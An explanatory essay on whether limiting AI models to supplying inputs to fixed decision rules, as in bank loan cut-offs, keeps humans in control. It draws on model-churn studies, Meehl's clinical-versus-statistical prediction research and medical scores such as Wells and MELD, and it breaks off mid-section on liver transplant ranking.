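# Does limiting AI to the inputs of a rule-based decision keep humans in control?

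## What it means to use AI only as an input to a fixed rule

A fixed rule is a decision procedure, written by people, that always gives the same result for the same inputs. Engineers also call it a deterministic policy. Banks apply fixed rules to loan applications, and public agencies apply them to benefit claims. In an input-only design, an artificial intelligence (AI) model supplies one or more of the inputs, and the rule produces the decision. Supporters hold that this leaves authority with the people who wrote the rule. Critics hold that the model's judgement, which nobody can fully inspect, still influences the decision through the inputs.

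A bank's rule for small loans can serve as the example. The bank approves an application if three conditions hold:

- the applicant earns at least 2,000 euros a month;
- the applicant has not defaulted on a debt in the past two years;
- the model's default score for the applicant is below 20%.

The default score is a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely an outcome is. The 20% is its cut-off, the value at which the rule's result changes. A clerk who has the three inputs can apply the rule in a few seconds without any expertise.

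### Scores, extracted facts and summaries

The economics paper *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) writes a decision based on a score as 1{r(X) > c}. The function r, which a computer has estimated from past data, turns a person's characteristics X into a score, and the rule makes the recommendation when the score exceeds c, a constant that somebody set beforehand. Nobody can look up the score in a document, because it estimates something that has not happened yet.

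An extracted fact is different because anyone can compare it with its source. If the bank's model read the monthly income off a scanned payslip, a clerk could check the figure against the payslip. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a pricing system for travel orders that relies on this. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, only extracts information and picks among discrete options, while a deterministic engine does all the arithmetic. This keeps the model from inventing sums, but it can still misread an order, so operators can confirm or override its work at several stages.

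Summaries are harder to classify as inputs. Suppose the bank adds an exception for people who defaulted because of illness, and an applicant sends forty pages of letters. A fixed rule cannot take prose as an input, so someone has to read the model's one-page summary and tick a box. The model then shapes the input indirectly, partly through what the summary leaves out. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on investment-banking tasks. The paper treats extraction as failing mainly through wrong facts and figures, and synthesis as failing through claims that no one can trace to a source and steps the model skipped. The weakest model trailed the leading ones by 0.84 points out of five on the simplest extraction task and by 2.15 on synthesis.

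### A readable rule with an unreadable part

In symbols, the loan decision is

D = f(x, s)

where D is the result, f the rule, x the checked facts (income and default record) and s the model's output. The output has a formula of its own, s = g(z), where g is the model and z is everything the model processes, perhaps several years of account transactions. Putting one into the other gives D = f(x, g(z)).

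Anyone can read the rule f, but once an applicant has passed the income and default tests, it reduces to "approve if g(z) is below 0.20". Any difference in the decisions for these applicants therefore comes from g.

The relevant property is decomposability, which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) defines as each part of a model, including each input, having an intuitive explanation. It concludes that some models fail this test because their inputs are too heavily engineered, however simple the rest of the model is. Billa (2026) still sorts models by this test in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For example, a decision tree branch labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" passes. A nurse can repeat the blood pressure reading, whereas the "default score" in "default score below 20%" only names the quantity that the AI model estimates, even though the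 two labels look similar.

The score has a public meaning for groups of applicants if it is calibrated, so that about 20% of those with a score of 20% default. But calibration establishes little about any one applicant, since a model that gave everyone the average default rate would also be calibrated.

### When the model changes and the rule does not

Suppose 1,000 people apply. The bank refuses 300 of them whatever the model's output, because they fail the income test, the default test or both. For the other 700, the score is a decisive input, meaning that a large enough change in the score alone would change the result. It is the only decisive input for applicants the bank refuses on the score alone. For those who pass all three tests, income is also decisive, because the bank would refuse them if they lost it.

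Then the supplier updates the model, and the new scores move 60 of the 700 people across the cut-off. Their results change even though the rule is the same. These 60 people are 6% of all applicants and 8.6% of those for whom the score was decisive. If 30 cross in each direction, the approval rate stays the same, and a manager who watches only that rate will not notice the change.

The number is invented but plausible. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues study predictive churn, the share of results that flip when a new model replaces an old one. They trained models on part of a dataset, retrained them on all of it and compared the results. On two lending datasets, between 0.7% and 5% of results flipped with a standard neural network, and up to 12% with a network that also estimates its own uncertainty. Accuracy hardly differed. Results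 can also flip when the new model is more accurate. If the old model is right in 90% of cases and the new one in 91%, anything from 1% to 19% of results may have flipped. The top of that range is a worst case, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement among similarly accurate models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because it depends on how far their predictions overlap, not on how many such models exist.

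Scores from language models have moved much further. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had commercial models review the same conference papers under the same instructions. The share of papers on the accept side of the scale fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. On a smaller set of papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but their accept shares differed by 44 points, so a large part of the change was in the general level of the scores. A bank whose scores shifted this way would have to change its rule to keep the same policy, for example by moving the cut-off to restore its old approval rate.

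Sometimes even that would fail. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced the model in a system that scores research proposals with its successor and kept everything else fixed. In three such swaps, 37%, 39% and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. They argue that recalibration can easily correct a shift of the whole scale, but that no new cut-off can undo a change in the order of the cases. One of the new models barely distinguished between cases, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. The same mechanism applies to the bank, but the size of the effect may differ, because a credit model fitted to repayment records is based on actual outcomes, unlike a language model's opinion of a proposal.

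A changed score changes the result only because of the cut-off. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, in which admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. For more than 70% of applicants, the two models' scores fell in different tenths of the score range. Yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The university never used the scores as cut-offs, and officers read them alongside essays and recommendation letters. The officers may have corrected for the scores or given them little weight. Under the loan rule, nobody can do either before the score determines the result.

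### Five meanings of control

Whether the people at the bank are "in control" depends on what the word covers. It can mean at least five things.

1. Setting the policy: choosing the conditions and the cut-off.
2. Predicting results: knowing in advance what the rule will do with a given applicant.
3. Checking an input: finding out whether the income figure or the score is right before the rule applies it.
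4. Correcting one case: departing from the rule's result for a particular applicant, which is an override.
5. Noticing that the system has gone wrong: detecting, over many cases, that the results no longer match what the bank intended.

After the model update, the bank can still set the policy, at least formally, but it is less able to predict the results. It may not know that its predictions need redoing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a company hosting a language model can change the model's behaviour without changing its version or the address customers use to reach it.

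Predictions can also fail without an update when the model processes free text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles while keeping every fact, then had three AI systems choose the remedy. Although the systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs.

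An AI-generated score is much harder to check than the income on a payslip. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that no human could understand from systems that a competent person could understand in principle but not in practice, because they are too large or because new versions replace them before anyone finishes reviewing them. They also warn that placing a person in the process does not ensure that the person can intervene. A loan officer who has the right to override a decision, but sees only "23%" on the screen and has ten minutes for the file, formally has the fourth kind of control but cannot exercise it in practice.

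People can notice failures without seeing inside the model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes treating uneven errors, across groups or between types of mistake, as grounds for demanding further disclosure. *RADE* (2026) offers a simpler way to check an update, which is to run both versions on the same stored cases and calculate the share whose outcome differs, in order "to make silent policy change visible". In the loan example, that share is 6%, even where the approval rate hasn't changed. The share doesn't show whether the old or new outcomes were better. This is especially hard for lenders to judge, because a bank learns which approved applicants default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

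### The case for the design

Defenders of this design first point out that people can read the fixed rule. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) separates signals, which may be noisy or learned, from a decision function that selects the same action whenever the signals are the same. One of Sun's examples is a score compared with a threshold. Sun grants that the separation does not remove uncertainty, but it lets people trace a failure to the signal, the policy or the execution.

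In a small experiment, a scheduling assistant had to choose between booking a meeting and asking for missing details. With all four details missing, a model that made the choice while generating its text succeeded in 10% of runs, and a version with an explicit rule succeeded in 100%. A second model with the explicit rule did worse when one detail was missing. Inspection showed that the estimate and the rule had mostly been right, but the component that wrote the question had asked about details already known, and the repair changed only that component.

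A fixed rule is also repeatable. Two applicants with the same income, record and score get the same answer, whatever day they apply. Formulas also often predict at least as well as people who weigh the same information using their own judgment. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that systems which reason from explicit, human-readable knowledge are generally deterministic and explainable, whereas a model that has been trained further may not repeat its earlier predictions. Defenders of limiting AI to inputs can cite this as a reason to keep the deciding step outside the model.

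The rule also limits the model's authority. It rejects an applicant who earns 1,500 euros even if the score is 1%. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system with the same structure. A program checks a bill against coded limits, and a language model judges whether the case notes support each item. The most severe finding sets the outcome, so a favourable reading by the model never cancels a breach of the limits. The program records the basis of every finding so that an auditor can trace which one produced the outcome, although the model's entry is an interpretation of the notes rather than a fact copied from them.

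Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction Machines*, put the argument in economic terms. A machine can predict rain, but only a person can judge how bad getting wet is compared with carrying an umbrella. The loan cut-off can express a judgement of that kind. If the bank gains G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, it breaks even at a default probability of G / (G + L). A cut-off of 20% therefore suits a bank for which one default costs as much as four repaid loans earn, a ratio that people chose without the model.

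Some researchers would keep the model out of individual decisions. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model drafts eligibility rules from British nationality law, with citations, and a deterministic program then applies them to applicants. The AI helps write f, and the formula no longer includes s. People can examine everything that will decide a case before the first applicant arrives, which the bank cannot do.

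### The case against it

Critics can accept all of this about f and still object that choosing f is only part of choosing the policy. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that bringing a predictive model into an intake process typically changes the programme itself, and that organisations should judge that change by its effects on decisions and outcomes. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), the question of whether a policy is desirable tends to give way to the simpler question of how well a model predicts a single outcome.

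Somebody at the bank decided whether "default" means thirty days late or ninety, and which past customers the model would learn from. Neither choice appears in the rule, but either could move people across the cut-off. The break-even calculation also depends on the model. Suppose that, after an update, applicants with a score of 20% in fact default 30% of the time. The same cut-off then suits a bank that loses only two and a third times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, a ratio nobody at the bank chose.

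Public bodies also face a procedural objection. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were equipment, even though the design of a system makes policy and so calls for reasoned deliberation and public participation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, they use two questions from American administrative law to identify which purchases need this process: whether the action limits the agency's future discretion, and whether it has legal consequences. A binding cut-off on a supplier's score seems to meet both conditions. It is also disputed whether the score itself is the "decision" in law, a question European judges have had to settle for credit scoring.

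The risk is greater when the model comes from an outside supplier. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) found that, under identical test conditions, language models from two vendors differed materially in the recommendations an organisation could get from them. It concludes that an organisation which cannot see how its supplier has weighted different people's interests will pass on value judgements it cannot detect. This matters more for recommendations and summaries than for a default probability, which leaves less room for values. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when decision-makers justify secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that applicants will game the system, the secrecy can hide choices that benefit the decision-makers at the public's expense.

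Defenders and critics measure the model's authority differently. Defenders point to the 300 applicants whom no score could have helped, while critics point to the 700 whose outcome the score could decide. People also may not keep the share of judgement that the design reserves for them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows in an economic model that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

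## Research on human judgement as an input to formulas

The claim that formulas often predict at least as well as people comes from a debate in psychology that is older than AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two methods better predicts outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. One is clinical judgement, in which someone reads a case file and forms an opinion. The term covers parole officers and bankers as well as doctors. The other is mechanical combination, in which a formula or table turns the contents of the file into an answer.

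Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that comparing a person with a formula requires a question with a small number of possible answers and the same data for both. Those data can include impressions. For example, a clinician may have to watch a patient's face and record what they see before any formula can use it. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

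In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer sorted studies by how the researchers had collected their data and, separately, by how they had combined them. For example, an interviewer's rating can go into an equation, and a person can weigh up test scores in their head. He suggested that clinicians might contribute most by supplying ratings for a formula to combine. An input-only design divides the work in the same way, with an AI model in the clinician's role.

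### A comparison across 136 studies

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) collected 136 studies that compared people's predictions with those of formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the selection criteria. Each study predicted human behaviour or something about health, and reported the accuracy of at least one person's predictions and at least one formula's. The person had to have all the data that the formula had. In most of the studies the person had more, which gave people a slight advantage.

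The formula was notably better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and notably worse in 8. (Grove and Meehl's earlier report of the analysis has 64, 64 and 8.) A difference counted as notable if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. Experience and professional training made almost no difference to how well people did compared with the formulas, and the eight studies in which people did notably better had nothing obvious in common.

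People did relatively worse when the data included an interview. A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, which Grove and Meehl recount, illustrates how extra information can fail to help. College counsellors predicted new students' grades from an aptitude test, the school record, several more tests, an eight-page form and a personal interview. An equation that used only the aptitude test and the school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

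Nearly half of the 136 comparisons were ties, so the research doesn't show that people are usually much worse. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because formulas cost less. A bank could also choose between equally accurate methods on other grounds, such as whether anyone can read the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, cite a lending study in which the formula did moderately better. Loan officers had to pick out the 30 firms in a group of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method.

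Many of these formulas used hard information, meaning recorded facts that somebody could check. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Such a success supports a rule based on employment records and conviction counts more strongly than one based on an AI model's opinion. The relevant studies for a rule based on opinion are those whose formulas also used opinions.

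### Formulas that combine opinions

The best-known example is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. As Dawes and colleagues describe it, pathologists looked at slides of patients' biopsies and rated each one on nine features they considered relevant to severity, then gave it an overall severity rating. Einhorn compared both sets of ratings with how long the patients lived.

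The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival. A formula that combined the nine separate ratings did predict it, modestly but significantly. In symbols, the formula has the form

predicted survival = a + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

where r₁ to r₉ are the pathologist's ratings, a is a constant, and the weights w come from patients whose survival the researcher already knows. Einhorn developed the formulas first and then validated them, which guards against weights that only fit the quirks of one group of patients. Since the same experts looked at the same slides, the difference lay in the combining. The pathologists had seen something that mattered, and lost it when they summed it up in their heads.

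In 1941 Phyllis Wittman used much vaguer inputs in a scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. According to Grove and Meehl, it had 30 items rated from social history and psychiatric examination, ranging from the duration of the illness to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Few people today would defend some of those items, but the total was useful. The scale correctly placed 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists managed 52% and 49%. Over all 343 patients and five outcome categories, that works out at roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists.

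Ratings can also be worthless. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three recorded facts (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is also low. Adding the interviewers' ratings of general risk to a formula could not have helped, because those ratings contained no useful information. Their rating of how violent a prisoner might be did slightly better, correlating 0.27 with the seriousness of new crimes among those convicted again, but a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated 0.45.

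Einhorn's result is therefore a reason to test expert ratings as inputs before trusting them. Dawes and colleagues recommend this, and would allow even an interviewer's liking for a candidate into a formula, provided someone then checks whether it predicts anything.

Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, take the argument furthest. They accept the clinicians' strongest objection, that tables of past frequencies cannot replace what an expert knows, but still want a mechanical rule to make the final decision. In their first study, prediction models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well compared with models fitted to data. In the second, a mechanical rule combined people's smaller judgements without their involvement, and the result was more accurate than their own overall predictions. This is close to the input-only design,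 except that humans supply the inputs instead of an AI model.

### Why people combine badly

Psychologists can statistically separate a person's predictions into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, and a consistent remainder. Any skill at seeing how the facts fit together should show up in the remainder. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part correlates with what later happens. This evidence suggests that people apply such intuition consistently, but that it doesn't make their predictions more accurate.

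The exact weights matter less than one might expect. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) compared people with several formulas, including some with random weights. The only constraint on these weights was that each had to have the right sign, so that better test results, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

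| What they predicted | People | Formula imitating the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
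| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights matched or beat the people in every row. Dawes had earlier thought that a formula imitating a judge does better than the judge because it leaves out headaches and boredom. The random weights suggested a simpler explanation, which is that almost any weighted sum works if the inputs are relevant and point the right way. In three rows equal weights even beat fitted ones, which Dawes put down to having too few cases for a stable fit. (In the larger collection of studies, Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights generally did best.)

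This supports the fixed rule, because a bank can choose simple weights that anyone can read and probably lose little accuracy. But it also supports critics of the rule, because if the weights hardly matter, most of a formula's predictive power comes from how its inputs are selected and measured. Dawes limited people's role in these predictions to choosing the variables. In the loan example, the bank chose to use a default score, but the supplier chose nearly everything that goes into it.

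A sum also limits the effect of a single error. If a pathologist misjudges one feature out of nine, the other eight still count, whereas under the loan rule nothing offsets an error in the score. Dawes reports that separate cut-offs may be the best possible rule when inputs are perfectly accurate, but that as inputs become noisier, the best rule moves towards one that lets strength on one input make up for weakness on another. A bank with a noisy default score might therefore predict better if a monthly income of 5,000 euros could offset a score of 21%. It may still prefer separate cut-offs because customers understand them, but it can't cite these studies as evidence that they are the most accurate choice.

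### When people overrule the formula

Meehl's best-known example concerns a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The table still gives a 90% chance that he will go, but anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, so overriding the table seems obviously right.

The mathematics of averages shows when overrides help. Recht groups together all people with the same recorded data and calls the share who have the outcome q. Suppose a predictor gives everyone in the group the probability p, and the penalty for each person is the squared distance between p and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). The average penalty is

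q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is smallest when p = q. The best prediction is simply the group's own rate. If 20% of a group of borrowers default, predicting 20% for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.16.

Suppose a loan officer changes the prediction to 10% for half of the group and 30% for the other half. If the officer is guessing, the penalty rises to 0.17. If the officer can tell the halves apart, and they default at rates of 10% and 30%, the penalty falls to 0.15. Overrides improve accuracy only when the person knows something that isn't in the recorded data. The bank can find out whether the officer is guessing by keeping a record. If the officer does know something, the bank may be able to add the relevant fact to the form.

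Meehl reached the same conclusion about broken legs. He accepted that clinicians sometimes notice them, but when a clinician said "This one is different", he wanted to know how often such claims had been right before. He thought clinicians should override the formula only if that record was better than the formula's.

Dawes and colleagues describe several early experiments in which experts saw a rule's output and could try to improve on it. In the few settings tested, the experts did worse than the rule alone. In one experiment, participants had to pick which candidate had won a baseball award, and learned that a simple rule about team standings was right 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than those who knew a lot, apparently because they used the rule more often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

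The most detailed evidence from real workplaces comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*. They studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Half the workers left within about three months, and training them was expensive. The firms introduced an online test that marked each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the results but still let them hire whom they liked.

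Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that adopted the test at different times and estimated that it made new workers stay about 25% longer. They also measured how often managers went against the test, counting an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. A manager's exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the most that were possible with the same applicants, and it averaged 22%. Among 445 managers, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter.

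To check whether these managers had unusually weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same workplace in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when reds had been hired first, with passed-over greens staying 14% longer than those reds and passed-over yellows 12% longer. The managers also didn't seem to be giving up longer stays for faster work, since workers' output per hour was no better where managers made more exceptions.

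The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager hired a yellow one instead, the study counted an exception the manager had not chosen to make. Hoffman and colleagues used several controls to limit this problem. They also warn that the result may not hold for skilled work, where a manager's impression could be more useful, and that removing discretion might demoralise managers. The 25% gain came while managers at every firm were still free to ignore the test, so the findings support limiting and recording overrides more than banning them.

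The studies also took the formula's inputs as given. A bank may also want overrides because an input can be wrong. Suppose the AI model has read a monthly income of 3,100 euros as 1,300. An officer who overrides the result is correcting for that error, not claiming to weigh the evidence better than the rule does, so the evidence against overrides has little bearing on such corrections. Checking the input would be better still, because the rule would then give the right result and there would be no exception to justify.

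### Knowledge that no form records

Critics of formulas object that the studies comparing them with experts left out part of what experts know. Dawes concedes that the early studies excluded information a judge may have that nobody can clearly code, or that only someone in the room can assess. Doctors who had examined the patient in person sometimes predicted better than the formula. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive care specialist who, after taking a history and doing a physical examination, predicted outcomes better than a standard severity score. They also mention business forecasters whose inside information was valuable enough that the researchers recommended "50% model and 50% manager".

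Defenders of formulas reply that people often had extra information and still predicted less accurately, as Sarbin's counsellors did with their interviews. They add that when extra information does help, designers can usually turn it into an input. Dawes and colleagues note that a later version of the intensive-care score predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors' judgement did. These replies are fairly strong on accuracy, but they depend on somebody noticing what is missing and collecting it for many patients.

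Some knowledge will never meet that condition because it matters only once. For example, there may be no other applicant whose bad year had the same cause. *Clinical Judgment and the Architecture of Reasoning in Psychiatry* makes a related complaint that standard diagnostic criteria gave insurers and researchers a common language but often constrained doctors' reasoning about individual patients. Recht adds that formulas will win a contest that judges predictions by their average, because they are designed to do well on average. A doctor or a trial judge may also consider benefits that no average captures, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about overall accuracy.

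AI changes this dispute because it lets a rule use information that once only a human reader could use. Recht recalls that in 1986 Meehl described computers as barely able to recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed health records. A bank could ask a model to read an applicant's forty pages of letters and rate how far illness explains an old default. In Einhorn's study, pathologists did this kind of coding and could explain a rating to a colleague, but now it happens inside the model.

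### From human raters to AI models

It isn't obvious whether an AI model belongs with the human judges or the formulas in Meehl's comparison. A credit model fitted to repayment records is a formula, however complicated, and the 136 studies included some early AI programs among the mechanical methods. The evidence that formulas beat people therefore supports the bank's model as much as the bank's rule. It gives no reason to think that a model that only supplies an input predicts better than one that makes the whole decision.

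A language model that reads a file and returns one overall rating looks more like Einhorn's pathologists. If it is like them, the bank should ask it for several narrow ratings and let a formula combine them. But it may not be, since a model could be much better than a person at weighing nine features together. The bank could test this by repeating Einhorn's design. It would have the model give both the separate ratings and the overall one, fit the formula to the separate ratings on some cases, and compare the formula with the overall rating on new cases whose outcomes are known.

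The line between rating and combining is also less clear than the design suggests. Dawes and colleagues point out that virtually every input to a formula involves some human processing, and that it is not always clear where coding ends and integration begins. The bank's rule treats both income and a default score as inputs, although reading an income off a payslip is plainly coding and producing a score from several years of transactions is integration.

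Fitted weights are also specific to the rater whose ratings were used to fit them. Einhorn's formula worked with the ratings those pathologists gave, and a stricter group might have needed different weights. A bank that replaces its AI model changes the rater for every applicant at once. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems to avoid this loss of accuracy.

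The main limit of these studies is that they measured accuracy, not control. A bank could use a highly accurate score without knowing why it refused a particular applicant. Conversely, a 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* argues that even if risk formulas are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, and so more open to democratic control and improvement. As a small example, the psychology department at the University of Oregon told applicants which formula it used for screening and what chance of admission each score carried. Applicants could work out their chances before paying the fee because the inputs were test scores and grades, which they already knew. They would have learned much less from a published rule that depended on an AI model's score.

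The research also mostly assumes that people don't deliberately skew the inputs. A pathologist rating slides for a study gains nothing by scoring one higher, but a doctor who wants a patient to have a scan, or a loan officer who wants an application approved, may know exactly which input would produce that result.

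## Doctors' inputs to diagnostic scores and transplant rankings

Emergency doctors already use a published rule that depends on an opaque judgement, without any AI. When they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung, many use the Wells score to decide who needs a scan. One of the score's two largest inputs is the doctor's own opinion. IAU's *Wells probability score for PE*, a Saudi university's reference page, lists the items and their points.

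| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg | 3 |
| Another diagnosis is less likely than embolism | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 |
| Immobile for more than three days, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer, under treatment in the past six months or palliative | 1 |

A total above 4 leads to a scan. At 4 or below, the doctor first orders a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clots in the blood. In *Excluding PE at the bedside without diagnostic imaging* (2001), the physician Philip Wells and colleagues studied 930 patients at four Canadian hospitals. They ruled out an embolism without a scan if the patient's clinical risk was low and the D-dimer test was negative.

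Suppose a woman arrives with chest pain and a pulse of 110, and nothing else in the table clearly applies. Her pulse gives her 1.5 points. Her doctor can then apply the rule correctly and reach either of two results. If the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely explanation, she gets another 3 points, for a total of 4.5, and goes for a scan. If the doctor thinks a strained muscle is just as likely, she stays at 1.5 and has a blood test, which may end the investigation.

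The doctor's opinion can add 3 points, and a patient who scores more than 4 gets the scan. The opinion therefore decides the result for every patient with between 1.5 and 4 points from the other six items. A patient with 0 or 1 point from those items can't exceed 4 whatever the doctor thinks, and a patient with more than 4 gets the scan anyway.

### What the opinion adds to the Wells score

Doctors often disagree about whether an embolism is more likely than another diagnosis. In one urban American emergency department, a senior doctor and a trainee separately assessed the same patients. Their agreement on this item was 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether the patient had a fast pulse was 0.94. Agreement was lowest, at 0.41, on whether the patient had been immobile, even though that seems like a plain fact.

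Disagreements of this kind can change the result. In *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer*, two reviewers scored the same patients at a New York public hospital. For 24% of the patients, one reviewer's Wells total meant "likely" and the other's meant "unlikely", though the opinion item may not explain every split. Both reviewers got the same answer with the revised Geneva score, which uses only objective findings. With the Wells score, they tended to disagree about patients whose risk really was intermediate. An embolism turned up in 10% of the patients both rated unlikely, 16% of those they disagreed about and 29% of those both rated likely.

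The opinion is also very informative. Testuz, Le Gal and colleagues (2006), in *Influence of specific alternative diagnoses on the probability of pulmonary embolism*, looked back at 913 patients in Switzerland and France whose doctors had recorded the best alternative diagnosis before the diagnostic tests. Of the patients whose doctor thought the alternative at least as likely as an embolism, 12% had an embolism, compared with 48% of the rest.

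The figure depended on which alternative the doctor had in mind. It was 27% for pneumonia but only 2% (one patient in 55) for anxiety and other psychiatric conditions. Testuz and colleagues advised against ending testing for the psychiatric group, although doctors could in theory have done so. This was partly because the group was small and partly because of what they called a "black box" effect, meaning that nobody knew what about these patients had made the doctors think of anxiety.

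Removing the doctor's opinion from the Wells score would make the score more repeatable but probably less accurate. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* found that the Wells score separated patients with and without a clot better than the revised Geneva score did, and suggests the doctor's opinion as one possible reason. The two scores also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the doctor's opinion contributes.

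The judgement item is also hard to automate. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* tested a program that calculates the score from hospital records, and the reviewers who checked its results gave every patient the item's 3 points. If everyone gets those points, every patient with a fast pulse crosses the cut-off, and the item no longer distinguishes between patients. A 2026 review, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, suggests that doctors may widely use a score with such a subjective item because the diagnosis is so hard.

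A doctor who slants an answer on a diagnostic score to get a patient scanned takes little away from other patients, but a patient who moves up an organ transplant waiting list moves ahead of someone else.

### False entries on liver forms

Germany has ranked most liver patients by a formula since 2006. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) predicts the risk of dying within three months, and patients with higher scores get earlier offers. As *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains, it uses three blood values: bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver does not clear; the international normalized ratio (INR), which measures how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail. The standard formula is

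MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre, and any value below 1 counts as 1.

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which makes a patient with failing kidneys look healthier. The rule corrects for this by setting creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions, or 24 hours of continuous dialysis, in the past week.

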